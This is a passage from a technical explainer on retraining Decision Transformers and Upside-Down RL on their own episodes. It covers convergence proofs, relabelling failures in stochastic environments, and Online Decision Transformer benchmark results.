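Swamy and colleagues independently derived the same correction. In their slot-machine game, a learner that did not treat its own actions as evidence matched the expert in every setting where the machine's feedback carried any information. Because they gave this learner the correct formula, the result shows that the corrected predictions help, but not that retraining will produce them.

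Old recordings complicate the repair. If a share m of the training data comes from the model's own attempts and the rest from the expert, the predicted chance of a prize is

(1 − m) × 1 + m × 1/2 = 1 − m/2

When half the data comes from the model's own actions, the prediction is 75%, and when 90% does, it is still 55%. Longer training doesn't help, because 1 − m/2 is the correct average for the mixed data. Labels showing who took each action could separate the two kinds of record. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an action the model took and the same action by an expert as entirely different symbols.

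The program must also keep the failed attempts. If it kept only the attempts that found a prize, the model's records would look just like the expert's, and the model would become falsely certain again.

Correct predictions don't by themselves improve the model's choices. With one try, the retrained model still wins half the time, which is the best anyone can do without knowing where the prize is. But suppose the model gets a second try. The expert never found a frog, so the expert's recordings don't show what to do after finding one. Before retraining, the model's second choice is therefore a guess. In the model's own records, the second try leads to a prize only when the model switches boxes. After retraining on those records, a model asked for a prize always switches after finding a frog, although no expert demonstrated this.

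### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested the repair of delusions on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches stayed the same in every episode, while those of the other five varied at random. The player flipped one switch per turn. The experts knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 flips.

A small transformer trained on the experts' games could learn the ten fixed switch settings but had to guess the other five. An expert who flipped one of those five always left it in the right position. The model's own flips were guesses, but it still treated them as evidence that the switches were right, so it predicted that the padlock would open.

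The researchers then trained the model on its own attempts, each beginning with a label that showed whether the padlock had opened. At test time they set this label to success. They measured delusion as the divergence between the model's predicted chance that the padlock was open and the true chance. A model that predicted certain success when the true chance was one in four would score 1.386.

| Training data | Delusion measure | Success rate |
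|---|---|---|
| Experts' games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Experts' games, then own attempts | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | not reported | 0.05% |

Retraining removed 87% of the measured delusion, but the success rate rose by less than one percentage point. The experiment is therefore good evidence that retraining corrects predictions, but weak evidence that it improves behaviour. The poor result from random play supports the claim that expert recordings teach the structure of the task, here the ten fixed settings, and that a shorter period of acting can then correct the false inferences.

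In a smaller version with three fixed and three random switches, the test loss settled higher when the model trained on its own attempts than when it trained on the experts' games. The theory predicts this, because the result of a guess is harder to predict than the result of an informed choice. The repair can therefore succeed even if the loss on the new data is higher.

### How better replies change the opening move

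In the safe-or-risky game, conditioning on a win makes the model's replies perfect immediately, but the model still opens with the risky move in only one game in seven.

Suppose the model now plays many games and trains on them. In these games the risky move wins every time and the safe move wins 60% of the time, so conditioning on a win multiplies the odds of the risky move by 1/0.6, or 5/3. Each later round of play and training multiplies the odds by 5/3 again.

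| Rounds of conditioning | Chance of the risky move | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (recorded players) | 50% | 35% |
| 1 | 14% | 66% |
| 2 | 22% | 69% |
| 3 | 32% | 73% |
| 5 | 56% | 83% |
| 10 | 94% | 98% |
| 14 | 99.2% | 99.7% |

The chance of the risky move passes 99% after 13 further rounds, but it first falls well below the recorded players' 50% and doesn't recover until the fifth round. The win rate never drops. In the second round it rises by only three percentage points, although the model was still losing a third of its games. A researcher who ended retraining when the gains became small would therefore stop far too early.

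Retraining takes only modestly longer when the winning route is rarer. If the risky route needed two correct replies, each from ten options, the recorded players would complete it 1% of the time. The model would need 18 further rounds instead of 13, provided the recordings contained the route.

Repeated retraining can also correct an error caused by luck. In an earlier example, a good action succeeded 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, but the recorded agents took the good action so rarely that each action accounted for half the successes. After the first round, the model therefore chooses each action half the time. In its own records, the good action accounts for nine times as many successes as the bad one, so the second round raises its probability to 90% and the third to 98.8%.

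### The convergence theorem

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated conditioning on success leads to an optimal policy under these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and every episode has the same length and starting state.
- The reward is 0 or 1, comes at the end, and has a probability that depends only on the final state and action.
- The policy chooses its action from the current state.
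- The starting policy gives every action in every state a probability above zero.
- Each round conditions exactly on success under the latest policy, which in practice would require unlimited records and a perfect fit.

If π_k is the policy after k rounds, the theorem says that some optimal policy π* exists with

D_KL(π* ‖ π_k) → 0 as k grows

Their incoherence measure κ then also tends to 0.

The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. When only one choice remains, k rounds of conditioning give

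π_k(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) · P(success|s,a)^k

The probability of a less successful action, relative to that of the best action, therefore shrinks by the same factor each round and approaches zero. Equally successful actions keep their original proportions. Once the final choices settle, the success rates of the choices just before them settle too, and the same reasoning then applies to those earlier choices.

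The paper's formula for the final policy is too loose because it lists the best actions at each step without regard to the state, and two equally good openings may need different continuations. Other proofs support the conclusion without it. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that a method that imitates every action in proportion to the return that followed it converges to an optimal policy when rewards are positive and the policy can represent any distribution of actions. The proof also covers continuous states and actions.

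The update Štrupl and colleagues derived for this method is the same one success conditioning makes. Brun and Sun later dropped the requirement that the starting policy try every action. Without that requirement, repeated conditioning reaches the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes. If the recorded players never made the winning reply, exact rounds of conditioning will never introduce it.

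The theorem doesn't directly cover recordings of an expert with hidden information, because the expert's actions depend on more than the state the model sees. When the model produces the recordings itself, its actions depend only on what it has observed. Russo notes that the theory covers such tasks if the whole history of observations is treated as the state. Repeated retraining towards numerical target returns, however, can fail to converge in a stochastic environment.

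### Why an exact round cannot lower the success rate

Russo's guarantee that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate has a short proof. Let Q(a) be the success rate after action a in some state, and V the average of these rates under the current policy π. Conditioning changes the probability of each action from π(a) to π(a)Q(a)/V. If later behaviour stayed the same, the new success rate would be

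Σ_a π(a) · Q(a)² / V = V + Var(Q)/V

Var(Q), the variance of the success rates across actions, can't be negative, so the choice at this state either helps or makes no difference. The same is true at every later state, so improvements there can only add to the gain.

At each state, three quantities are exactly equal:

relative one-step improvement = size of the policy change = action-influence

The policy change is the chi-squared divergence, Σ_a π(a) · (π₊(a)/π(a) − 1)², where π₊ is the new policy. *Action-influence*, Var(Q)/V², measures how much the choice of action affects the chance of success. It is the same quantity as C², which was 0.51 for the opening move in the safe-or-risky game.

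Researchers can use this equality to check for improvement without running new episodes. They calculate the policy change by comparing the old and new models on existing records. If the policy has hardly changed, the one-step improvement is also tiny, but the policy could be either already optimal or still improving slowly.

In Russo's choice between slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, all three quantities equal only 0.0001 for a player who starts by choosing at random, and one round closes 1% of the gap to the best possible rate. Each round multiplies the odds of the better machine by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. The number of rounds needed to choose it 99% of the time is therefore

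log 99 / log(0.505/0.495) ≈ 230

Slow progress matters less when the options are nearly equal. For a single choice with success rates between 0 and 1, Brun and Sun proved that log(1/D)/ε rounds are enough to come within ε of the best rate, where D is the starting probability of choosing a best action. If D is 1/2 and ε is 0.01, 70 rounds are enough, however close the options are.

Their guarantee for longer tasks is much weaker. It applies when later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. Its bound on the number of rounds grows as (1/ε)^p, where p depends on the task and has no upper limit. For example, if γ is 0.9, returns lie between 0 and 1, and the best action in the least promising state is initially worth 0.5, their explicit formula gives a p of about 98. Actual progress may be far faster, but the bound is of little use for predicting how long retraining will take.

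Brun and Sun also see an advantage in this slowness. Each update changes the policy gradually and never completely eliminates an action that the starting policy took, so new records still cover all those actions. A method that switches immediately to the action that looks best stops collecting evidence about the others.

A policy that always takes the same action in a given state has no variation to learn from, so exact conditioning leaves it unchanged. This matters for the original Decision Transformer on continuous control tasks, because it outputs a single action instead of a probability distribution. It would need added randomness to try other actions in the same state. The proofs also don't cover a network that trains on a limited sample and fits it imperfectly.

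### The tic-tac-toe experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested repeated retraining on the small Decision Transformer that they had trained on every possible game of tic-tac-toe. They asked it to win, recorded 10,000 games in which it moved first against an opponent that moved at random, and trained it on those games. They then repeated the process with the retrained model. The scores are averages over four repetitions of the experiment, and a draw counts as half a win.

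| Training | Asked to win, moving first | Asked to win, moving second | No request, moving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All possible games | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. The model also improved when moving second, although it had not practised that role.

The last column also helps check how closely each retrained model matches its training data. Without a request to win, a perfectly retrained model should play like the model that generated its latest training games. After one round, the retrained model scored 0.73, close to the 0.71 of the model that had played those games. After two rounds, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.82 for the model that had generated its latest games. The second round therefore seems to have reproduced its training data less faithfully than the first.

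Measured incoherence didn't fall steadily. For the first player, κ fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. For the second, it fell from 6.06 to 5.20 and then rose to 5.68. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the limit. Retraining improved play, but the experiment doesn't show that lower incoherence was the reason. The model may also have learned to exploit the random opponent's blunders or benefited from more training. The paper reports no comparison with a model trained for longer on the original games.

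### Why the outcomes must be real

A sequence model that predicts states and rewards as well as actions could generate entire episodes without an environment. In the box game, a model trained on the expert's records would open a box at random and always predict that the box held the prize. Training on these imagined episodes would reinforce that error.

The reason is general. OpenAI's *Part 3*, an introduction to policy optimisation, gives a short proof. Let P_w(x) be the probability that a model with adjustable weights w generates trajectory x. These probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so a small change in the weights can't change their sum. It follows that

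E[∇_w log P_w(x)] = 0 when x comes from the model itself

The gradient ∇_w log P_w(x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make x more likely. These directions average to zero over the model's own output. A finite sample can still move the weights by chance, but not systematically towards the truth.

When the model acts in a real environment, the environment determines the outcomes, not the model's predictions. If the model predicts a prize and the outcome is a frog, the recorded trajectory contains the frog, and training on it can correct the prediction. The actions still come from the model, however, so imitating all of them regardless of outcome leaves the policy unchanged on average. To improve the policy, training must use the outcomes to distinguish good actions from bad ones, either by selecting successful trajectories or by labelling each trajectory with its return.

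Russo shows what selection adds. If the model takes one small training step on its own successful trajectories, the average direction of that step is

(1/ρ) · ∇_w ρ

where ρ is the current success rate. This is the direction that raises the success rate fastest. The match is exact only for the first step on a fresh batch, because the model then changes while the records stay the same. Further steps move it towards the success-conditioned version of the old policy.

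Work on image generators leads to a similar conclusion. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a model that generates K samples at a time and retrains on one of them. The chance of selecting a sample is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. They proved that each round raises the average of e^r by at least

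((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*)

where r* is the highest reward the initial model can reach. With K = 1 there is no selection, and the guaranteed gain is zero. With more samples, the gain depends on how much their rewards vary, just as it depends on the variation between actions in success conditioning.

Their main convergence result assumes that the initial model has some chance of producing a best sample. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) makes the same assumption when people's preferences vary. For a Decision Transformer, the equivalent condition is that the starting policy must sometimes take the right actions.

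Ferbach and colleagues also studied retraining that mixes original data into every round. The average of e^r still rises above its starting level, but the model stays close to the original distribution instead of converging on the best samples. Mixing in old data therefore makes retraining more stable but also preserves some of the behaviour that retraining was meant to change.

A simulator can supply the real outcomes if it follows the true rules of the task. In the box game, it would have to place the prize before the model chose a box and leave it there. A simulator trained only on the expert's recordings would put the prize in whichever box the model opened, so no amount of practice in it would correct the delusion.

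## When does repeated retraining settle on the wrong behaviour?

The convergence theorem of Douglas and colleagues applies to a model that always receives the same request and trains on the episodes it produces in response. In Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, by contrast, the user can request many outcomes, and the program relabels each episode with the outcome that occurred. In a stochastic environment, this hindsight relabelling can leave the model performing permanently worse than the best policy.

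### Two buttons and two lamps

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves that repeated retraining can settle on the wrong behaviour, using an environment small enough to solve by hand. The environment amounts to a machine with two buttons and two lamps. In one version, the left button lights the red lamp 60% of the time and the blue lamp 40% of the time, and the right button does the reverse. In each episode the user requests red or blue, equally often, and the model presses one button. The best policy presses left for red and right for blue, and succeeds 60% of the time.

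Suppose the model already follows that policy and plays 1,000 episodes.

| Request | Button pressed | Red lamp lit | Blue lamp lit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (500 episodes) | Left | 300 | 200 |
| Blue (500 episodes) | Right | 200 | 300 |

After relabelling, 500 episodes carry the label "red", 300 with a left press and 200 with a right press. All the records are true, since those 200 right presses did light the red lamp. But a model that fits them exactly presses left for only 60% of red requests and, by symmetry, right for only 60% of blue ones. Its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

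Another round of retraining changes nothing, because the retrained model still presses each button 500 times in total, and the red label again covers 300 left presses and 200 right ones. A model that starts by pressing at random ends up in the same place. It rises from 50% to 52% in one round and stays there. In simulations with 10,000 episodes per round, Štrupl and colleagues found that the policy stayed constant after the first round, apart from sampling noise. The "divergence" in their title therefore refers to a departure from the best policy, without oscillation or runaway growth.

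If each button lights its usual lamp with probability p, the success rate lost to retraining is

p − (p² + (1 − p)²) = (2p − 1)(1 − p)

The loss is greatest at p = 0.75, where the model succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 75%. There is no loss when the buttons are perfectly reliable, or at p = 0.5, where the choice of button makes no difference.

### One pool of actions for every request

Štrupl and colleagues traced the problem to the update that relabelling produces. If π_k(a|s,g) is the probability of action a in state s for request g after k rounds, then

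π_{k+1}(a|s,g) ∝ P_k(g|s,a) · π̄_k(a|s)

where P_k(g|s,a) is how often outcome g followed the action, and π̄_k is the policy averaged over all requests. Whatever the model had learned about red requests in particular disappears into that average. Only the outcome probabilities can then separate red from blue, and noisy outcomes separate them imperfectly.

They proved that the policies cannot approach the best one if, one step before the end, two goals have no best action in common and every action has some chance of reaching either. A policy could answer red requests almost perfectly only if the pool consisted almost entirely of left presses, and blue requests only if it consisted almost entirely of right presses. Their proof covers only the last step of a task, but they expect similar counterexamples for longer tasks, where the average also mixes requests with different time limits.

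Russo's guarantee is that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate below that of the policy that produced the data. Here that policy is the pool, which presses each button half the time and lights the red lamp in 50% of episodes. Conditioning on red raises this to 52%, so the fall from 60% to 52% doesn't contradict the guarantee. Each round starts from the same pool again, so the gains never accumulate.

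### Reward-weighted regression keeps the requests apart

The simplest repair is to keep only the episodes in which the requested lamp lit. The optimal model's records for red then contain 300 left presses and no right ones, and retraining leaves the policy as it was. The update becomes

π_{k+1}(a|s,g) ∝ P_k(g|s,a) · π_k(a|s,g)

with the policy for request g in place of the average. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, point out that this is *reward-weighted regression*, which imitates each action in proportion to the reward that followed it. Here the reward is 1 for a fulfilled request and 0 otherwise.

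The table compares the two updates for a model that starts by pressing at random, with p = 0.6.

| Rounds | Success rate, all episodes relabelled | Success rate, only fulfilled requests kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 52% |
| 2 | 52% | 53.8% |
| 5 | 52% | 57.7% |
| 12 | 52% | 59.8% |

When the program keeps only fulfilled requests, each round multiplies the odds of the right choice by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and the success rate approaches the best possible 60%.

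Reward-weighted regression is much older than the Decision Transformer. Dayan and Hinton studied it in 1997 for a single repeated choice, and Peters and Schaal in 2007 for tasks with immediate rewards. Others later extended it to whole episodes. Early proofs showed that it never makes the policy worse, but the proof that it converges to an optimal policy, which also covers stochastic environments, came only in 2021.

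Unlike relabelling, training only on episodes that fulfil their request wastes data. A model that presses at random fulfils half of its requests, so the other half of its episodes go unused. If there were 100 equally likely outcomes instead of two, 99% of the early episodes would go unused.

### Repeating the gamble

Always setting the same target return avoids the shared pool. But in the gambling environment, where the safe action always returns 1 and the small gamble returns either 1 or −6, a model with a target of 1 still gambles a third of the time after one round of retraining.

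Suppose the model keeps acting with that target and retraining. Relabelling now does no harm, because a small gamble that loses is labelled −6, and −6 is never used as a target. Every safe action keeps the label 1, but only half of the small gambles do, so the odds of the safe action over the small gamble double each round.

| Round | Probability of the safe action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
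| 1 | 67% | −0.17 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 89% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.89 |
| 7 | 99% | 0.97 |

Requesting other targets as well brings winning gambles back into the records labelled 1. If the program requests −6 in a tenth of the episodes, the model always takes the small gamble in those episodes, and half of those gambles win and join the records labelled 1. When the target is 1, the model then settles at 89% safe actions. If half of the episodes request −6, the safe action gradually disappears.

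With a target of 5, retraining fails even though the target never changes. Only the large gamble can return 5, so the model takes it every time from the first round on. Half of its new episodes return 5, and all of those contain the large gamble, so each round of training leads the model to the same choice. Its average reward stays at −5, and the safe action never appears in its new episodes. The gamble loses 15 in the other half, but those episodes are labelled −15, so training on them doesn't change what the model does when its target is 5.

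This result is consistent with the theorem of Douglas and colleagues. If success means a return of exactly 5, the large gamble is the optimal policy, with a success rate of 50%, so retraining has found the best policy for an objective the user did not want.

The table shows where repeated retraining leads under several success criteria when it starts from random choices. Under Russo's faithful label, a trajectory's chance of counting as a success equals its rescaled return.

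| Criterion | Action it settles on | Rounds until 99% | Average reward in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful label | Safe action | 19 | 1 |
| Return of 1 or more | Safe action | 8 | 1 |
| Return of exactly 1 | Safe action | 7 | 1 |
| Return of 5 | Large gamble | 1 | −5 |

After many rounds of retraining on a single choice, only the action with the highest success rate remains in the data. Retraining with a substitute label therefore still settles on the right action if the substitute ranks that action first, even if it ranks the others badly, and it can do so much faster than with the faithful label. If the substitute ranks a wrong action first, the right action eventually disappears from the data.

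The faithful label avoids settling on the wrong behaviour because it produces the same update as reward-weighted regression on the rescaled returns. The weights must be positive, and the constant added to the returns to make them positive affects how many rounds retraining takes. Adding 100 to every return instead of 15 would raise the number of rounds from 19 to about 130.

Retraining can settle on the wrong behaviour when a program chooses its own target returns. The 2019 algorithm of Srivastava and colleagues draws its next targets from the highest returns recorded so far. Štrupl and colleagues say this backfires when high returns are unlikely even with the best actions, moderate ones are easy to get, and attempts at high ones can end very badly. The gambling environment meets these conditions, and a single lucky return of 5 would be enough to move the target to 5. But choosing targets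 this way helps when the only possible returns are 0 and 1 and the model trains on segments that run to the end of the episode. The store of episodes then fills with successes that the model achieved when asked for success, and the algorithm becomes reward-weighted regression.

### How nearly deterministic must the environment be?

Despite the 2022 counterexample, relabelling methods often work well in practice. The 2025 paper's explanation is that many of the tasks used to test them, such as simulated robots, are only slightly random. Its analysis covers repeated Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning in general. The ordinary Decision Transformer corresponds roughly to a single round, and the Online Decision Transformer to repeated rounds with an added incentive to keep its actions varied.

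The results assume finitely many states and actions, unlimited data and an exact fit. They also assume that the mix of requests stays fixed and that the program doesn't store old trajectories. They therefore describe the training rule under ideal conditions, and using a real transformer adds further errors.

In a deterministic environment, one round of retraining is enough if the starting policy has some chance of taking every action. The retrained model then fulfils every achievable request it encounters, and further rounds preserve this, because an action that once led to the requested outcome can always do so again. The model's behaviour is optimal only for the request, so a user who wants the highest return still has to ask for it.

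The model stays close to optimal when the environment is close to deterministic. Štrupl and colleagues measure this closeness by δ, the largest total difference, for any state and action, between the environment's next-state probabilities and those of a deterministic one. They proved that, for any fixed number of rounds, a small enough δ keeps the loss below any chosen positive limit. On the two-button machine, δ is 2(1 − p), and the loss is never more than δ/2.

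That theorem doesn't establish whether δ must shrink as the number of rounds grows. Nobody has proved that the policies converge in general, so the analysis covers the policies to which the sequence keeps returning. There are results for two special cases. In the first, training episodes sometimes start from each relevant combination of state, request and remaining time. In the second, every relevant situation has a single best action in the deterministic environment.

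In the case with varied starting points, let x_k be the probability of choosing a best action after k rounds. After enough rounds,

x_{k+1} ≥ x_k / (x_k + γ)

where γ depends on δ, the length of the task and how often episodes start from each combination. Repeating this inequality pushes x_k up to at least about 1 − γ, whatever the starting policy. For the two-button machine, γ works out as 2(1 − p)/(2p − 1). With p = 0.99, the bound promises a probability of at least 98%, and the true value is 99%. With p = 0.9, it promises 75% when the truth is 90%. At p = 0.75 or below it promises nothing.

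The authors acknowledge that the bound becomes very loose for larger tasks. For a task of 10 steps with 100 equally likely starting combinations, it guarantees nothing unless each action departs from its usual outcome less than about once in 55,000 tries. The theorem is good evidence that slight randomness does limited damage, but practitioners can't use it to determine how much randomness a real robot can tolerate.

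In their simulations of a random walk between three positions, further rounds of retraining raised the success rate when there was little randomness and lowered it when there was a lot. At one intermediate level (δ = 0.25), the success rate rose sharply in the first few rounds and then slowly declined. The best policy tended to appear between the first and third rounds, so anyone retraining this way has reason to measure each version and keep the best one.

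### Vanishingly rare events can change the policy

Štrupl and colleagues also proved that from the second round onwards, the policy can be a discontinuous function of the environment, so an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can change the policy by a large amount.

A variant of the lamp machine shows how this can happen. Suppose the right button always lights the red lamp, and the left button does too, except that once in a million presses it lights the blue lamp instead. The program still requests blue in half of the episodes. After one round of training on unlimited data, the model always presses left when asked for blue, because only left presses are ever labelled "blue". When asked for red, it presses left about half the time. Its next batch of episodes therefore contains 75% left presses, nearly all labelled "red", so after the second round it presses left for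 75% of red requests. If the right button had been the one that occasionally lit the blue lamp, the model would have pressed left for only 25% of red requests.

Here the jump is harmless because both buttons light the red lamp. This has been proved for deterministic environments in general. The model may switch abruptly between equally good actions, but the combined probability of the best actions changes smoothly, and so does the success rate.

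In a stochastic environment, a tiny difference in the environment can cause a large difference in the success rate. Suppose the left button lights a red lamp on 90% of presses and the right button on 50%, while nearly all other presses light a white lamp. One of the buttons also lights a blue lamp once in a million presses, which a researcher would probably never see. After one round of training on random presses, the model fulfils 76% of requests for red. After the second round, it fulfils 86% if the left button lights the blue lamp, but only 68% if the right button does, so this rare event determines whether retraining helps or hurts.

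Repeated retraining can settle on the wrong behaviour when the model is asked for an outcome that almost never occurs. Flukes then determine how the model acts, and its actions are added to the training data for every other request. Users of Decision Transformers do something similar when they set a target above any achievable return.

### The price of added randomness

Their most general result concerns a regularised version, which mixes some random behaviour into the policy after each round:

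new policy = (1 − ε) × retrained policy + ε × uniformly random policy

This resembles the Online Decision Transformer, although that method rewards varied actions during training instead of mixing in random ones. Because the model now tries every action in every round, the proof no longer needs the two special cases. It shows that when the environment is nearly deterministic, repeated retraining leads to policies close to the optimal policy mixed with the same share of random actions.

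But that random share never goes away. If m of the M actions in a state are best, the regularised model chooses one of them with probability

1 − ε(1 − m/M)

even in a perfectly deterministic environment. With ε = 0.1 and one best action out of four, this is 92.5%. In a task of 10 steps where a single wrong action is fatal, the model would succeed only 46% of the time.

A smaller ε reduces this loss but weakens the guarantee. The bound on how often the model visits each relevant situation contains the factor (ε/M)^N for a task of N steps. In the same example, that factor is about 10⁻¹⁶, so the environment would have to be effectively deterministic for the explicit bound to apply.

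### Which assumptions decide the outcome

The favourable and unfavourable results rest on different assumptions. All of them suppose unlimited data and an exact fit.

| Result | Requests | Does relabelling mix requests? | Is success the true objective? | Environment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and colleagues | One fixed success event | No | Yes | Either kind | Converges to an optimal policy |
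| Russo | One fixed success event | No | Yes, with a separate formula for substitutes | Either kind | A round never lowers the success rate |
| Reward-weighted regression | One reward, or each request separately | No | Yes | Either kind | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Štrupl and colleagues, 2022 | Many | Yes | Yes | Stochastic | Can stay below the optimum for good |
| Štrupl and colleagues, 2025 | Many | Yes | Yes | Deterministic or nearly so | Optimal or nearly so, in the cases covered |
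| Gambling with a target of 5 | One | No | No | Stochastic | Settles on the worst action |

A Decision Transformer can fall into the unfavourable rows even if the user always sets the same target, because the control program subtracts each reward from the target as it is earned. Suppose the target is always 10 and two episodes reach the same state, one having earned 4 and the other 7, so the first still needs 6 and the second needs 3. If the second episode then earns 6 by luck, relabelling adds its actions to the examples of how to earn 6 from that state, although the model chose them to earn 3. A model that sees the whole episode can tell the two cases apart by the rewards already received, but one that sees only the last 20 steps may not be able to. In that case, actions chosen for different requests are pooled again.

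## How does the Online Decision Transformer retrain, and how much does it gain?

The assumptions behind these convergence results don't hold in practice. A practical program has a few hundred new episodes instead of unlimited data, a network that fits them imperfectly, and old recordings mixed in with the new ones. Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) tested retraining under these conditions in *Online Decision Transformer*. Their system still learns by predicting the actions in its training data, and its loss has no reward term, so any improvement has to come from which episodes it trains on and how they are labeled.

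### The retraining loop

Training begins with the recordings but stops early. Models that went on to retrain first received 5,000 to 10,000 gradient updates, compared with 100,000 for models meant to stay offline, because Zheng and colleagues found that training to convergence could hurt exploration. The program then works as follows:

1. Fill a buffer with the recorded trajectories that have the highest returns (1,000 for walking robots, 1,500 for mazes).
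2. Ask the model for twice an expert's return and let it act for one episode. On Hopper this target is 7,200, compared with 3,600 when the researchers test the model.
3. Replace the returns-to-go used during the episode with the sums of the rewards that really followed. This step is hindsight return relabelling.
4. Add the episode to the buffer and delete the oldest trajectory, whatever their returns.
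5. Make 300 gradient updates, each on 256 segments of up to 20 steps from the buffer, then return to step 2.

For example, suppose the program sets a target return of 10 and the episode's three rewards are 2, 0 and 3. The model acts on returns-to-go of 10, 8 and 8, but later trains on 5, 3 and 3.

No Hopper episode can return 7,200, so no relabelled training example starts with that number. The method therefore depends on the network responding to an impossible target with its best behaviour. The pretrained Hopper model did roughly this, as its return rose with the target and then levelled off, even for targets far above anything in the recordings. If this continues during retraining, an unusually good episode, which receives one of the highest labels in the buffer, will influence what the model does next time.

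### Keeping the actions varied

The original Decision Transformer outputs a single action for continuous control, but the online version outputs a mean and a variance for each action dimension and samples the action from the resulting normal distribution. The loss becomes the negative log of the probability density that the network assigns to the action in the buffer.

Nothing in this loss keeps the actions varied, so Zheng and colleagues also require a minimum *entropy*, a measure of how spread out the model's choices are:

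(1/K) · Σ H[π(a_t | recent states and returns-to-go)] ≥ β

H is the entropy at one step, K is the context length, and β is minus the number of action dimensions, so it is −3 for Hopper. The entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. For a normal distribution, this minimum corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09 in each dimension, where motor commands range from −1 to 1.

The entropy minimum applies to the average over K steps. With K = 2, entropies of −1 and −5 would satisfy the minimum, so the model could vary its actions at one step and place a foot precisely at the next. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a conventional online method that also encourages varied actions, sets the minimum for each step and would rule out the −5.

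To enforce the constraint, the program multiplies the average entropy by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the loss. It raises λ when the entropy is below the minimum β and lowers λ when it is above. In one Hopper run, the entropy stayed above the minimum and λ fell to zero. On Walker2d, the entropy settled at the minimum, and λ reached the same value between 0 and 1 from starting values as far apart as 1 and 100.

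In tests, the model uses the mean action instead of drawing one at random, which generally earns a higher return. This avoids much of the permanent loss of return that random actions cause in the regularised version that Štrupl and colleagues analysed.

### Results after 200,000 steps

Zheng and colleagues trained ten models per dataset, each with a different random seed, and allowed each one 200,000 steps in the environment. They compared the results with those of IQL, a value-based method that also continued training online. The table gives average normalised scores.

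| Dataset | Online Decision Transformer, offline only | After retraining | IQL, offline only | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 66.95 | 97.54 | 63.81 | 66.79 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 86.64 | 88.89 | 92.13 | 96.23 |
| Walker2d medium | 72.19 | 76.79 | 79.89 | 80.33 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 68.92 | 76.86 | 73.67 | 70.55 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.72 | 42.16 | 47.37 | 47.41 |
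| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 39.99 | 40.42 | 44.10 | 44.14 |
| Ant medium | 91.33 | 90.79 | 99.92 | 100.85 |
| Ant medium-replay | 86.56 | 91.57 | 91.21 | 91.36 |
| **Total** | 555.30 | 605.02 | 592.10 | 597.66 |

Across the eight datasets, the Online Decision Transformer gained 49.72 points in total and IQL only 5.56, but IQL started much higher, and their final totals are almost equal. Hopper medium accounted for 30.59 of the Online Decision Transformer's points. On the other seven datasets, it gained an average of less than three points each, which is within the usual spread between training runs. IQL finished ahead on five of the eight.

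The maze results are similar. On AntMaze-umaze, the simplest AntMaze layout, the Online Decision Transformer rose from 53.1 to 88.5, about where IQL had started (87.1). On a more varied dataset for the same maze, it gained about eight points while IQL lost 7.6. (The main results list a final score of 56.00 there, but the stated gain of 7.99 matches the 58.19 in the appendix.)

Much higher scores were possible on HalfCheetah. SAC reached 55.73 in the same 200,000 steps without any recordings. *Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Kay and colleagues, 2023) later used the same number of steps to raise the HalfCheetah medium score from 46.99 to 69.69 with TD3, a conventional method that adjusts actions to increase their estimated value.

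Slow turnover in the buffer may explain part of the stagnation, but it can't explain all of it. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so 200,000 steps give only 200 new episodes. The medium dataset contains about 1,000 trajectories, so the buffer starts with nearly all of them, good and bad, and four-fifths remain at the end. But Yan, Schwing and Wang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers*, allowed up to 500,000 steps, enough to replace half of such a buffer, and the final score was still 42.27.

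### How much of the gain comes from the new episodes

The offline scores in the table come from separate models, which had 100,000 updates on the recordings and used different settings from the models that were later retrained. On Hopper medium, for example, the offline model used the last 20 steps when tested, while the retrained model used only the last five.

Yan and colleagues measured the gain from the model's actual score when retraining began, using five training runs per dataset. Their final scores on the eight datasets total 591, close to the 605 reported in 2022, but the gains total 193, almost four times the original figure. HalfCheetah medium shows why, since the model started there at about 23 and gained 19 points, only to reach the level that longer training on the recordings achieves by itself. Most of that gain probably made up for the short pretraining. The comparison with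 fully trained offline models is therefore the better guide to what acting in the environment adds.

By that standard, the Hopper medium result is solid. Yan and colleagues obtained 97.84, and Luo and Zhu (2026), in *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients*, obtained 98.02 with three runs. Selecting the best recordings for the buffer explains little of the result, because Zheng and colleagues found that a random selection did only slightly worse. But they didn't test a model that kept training on the same buffer without new episodes, so it's uncertain how much the new episodes contributed.

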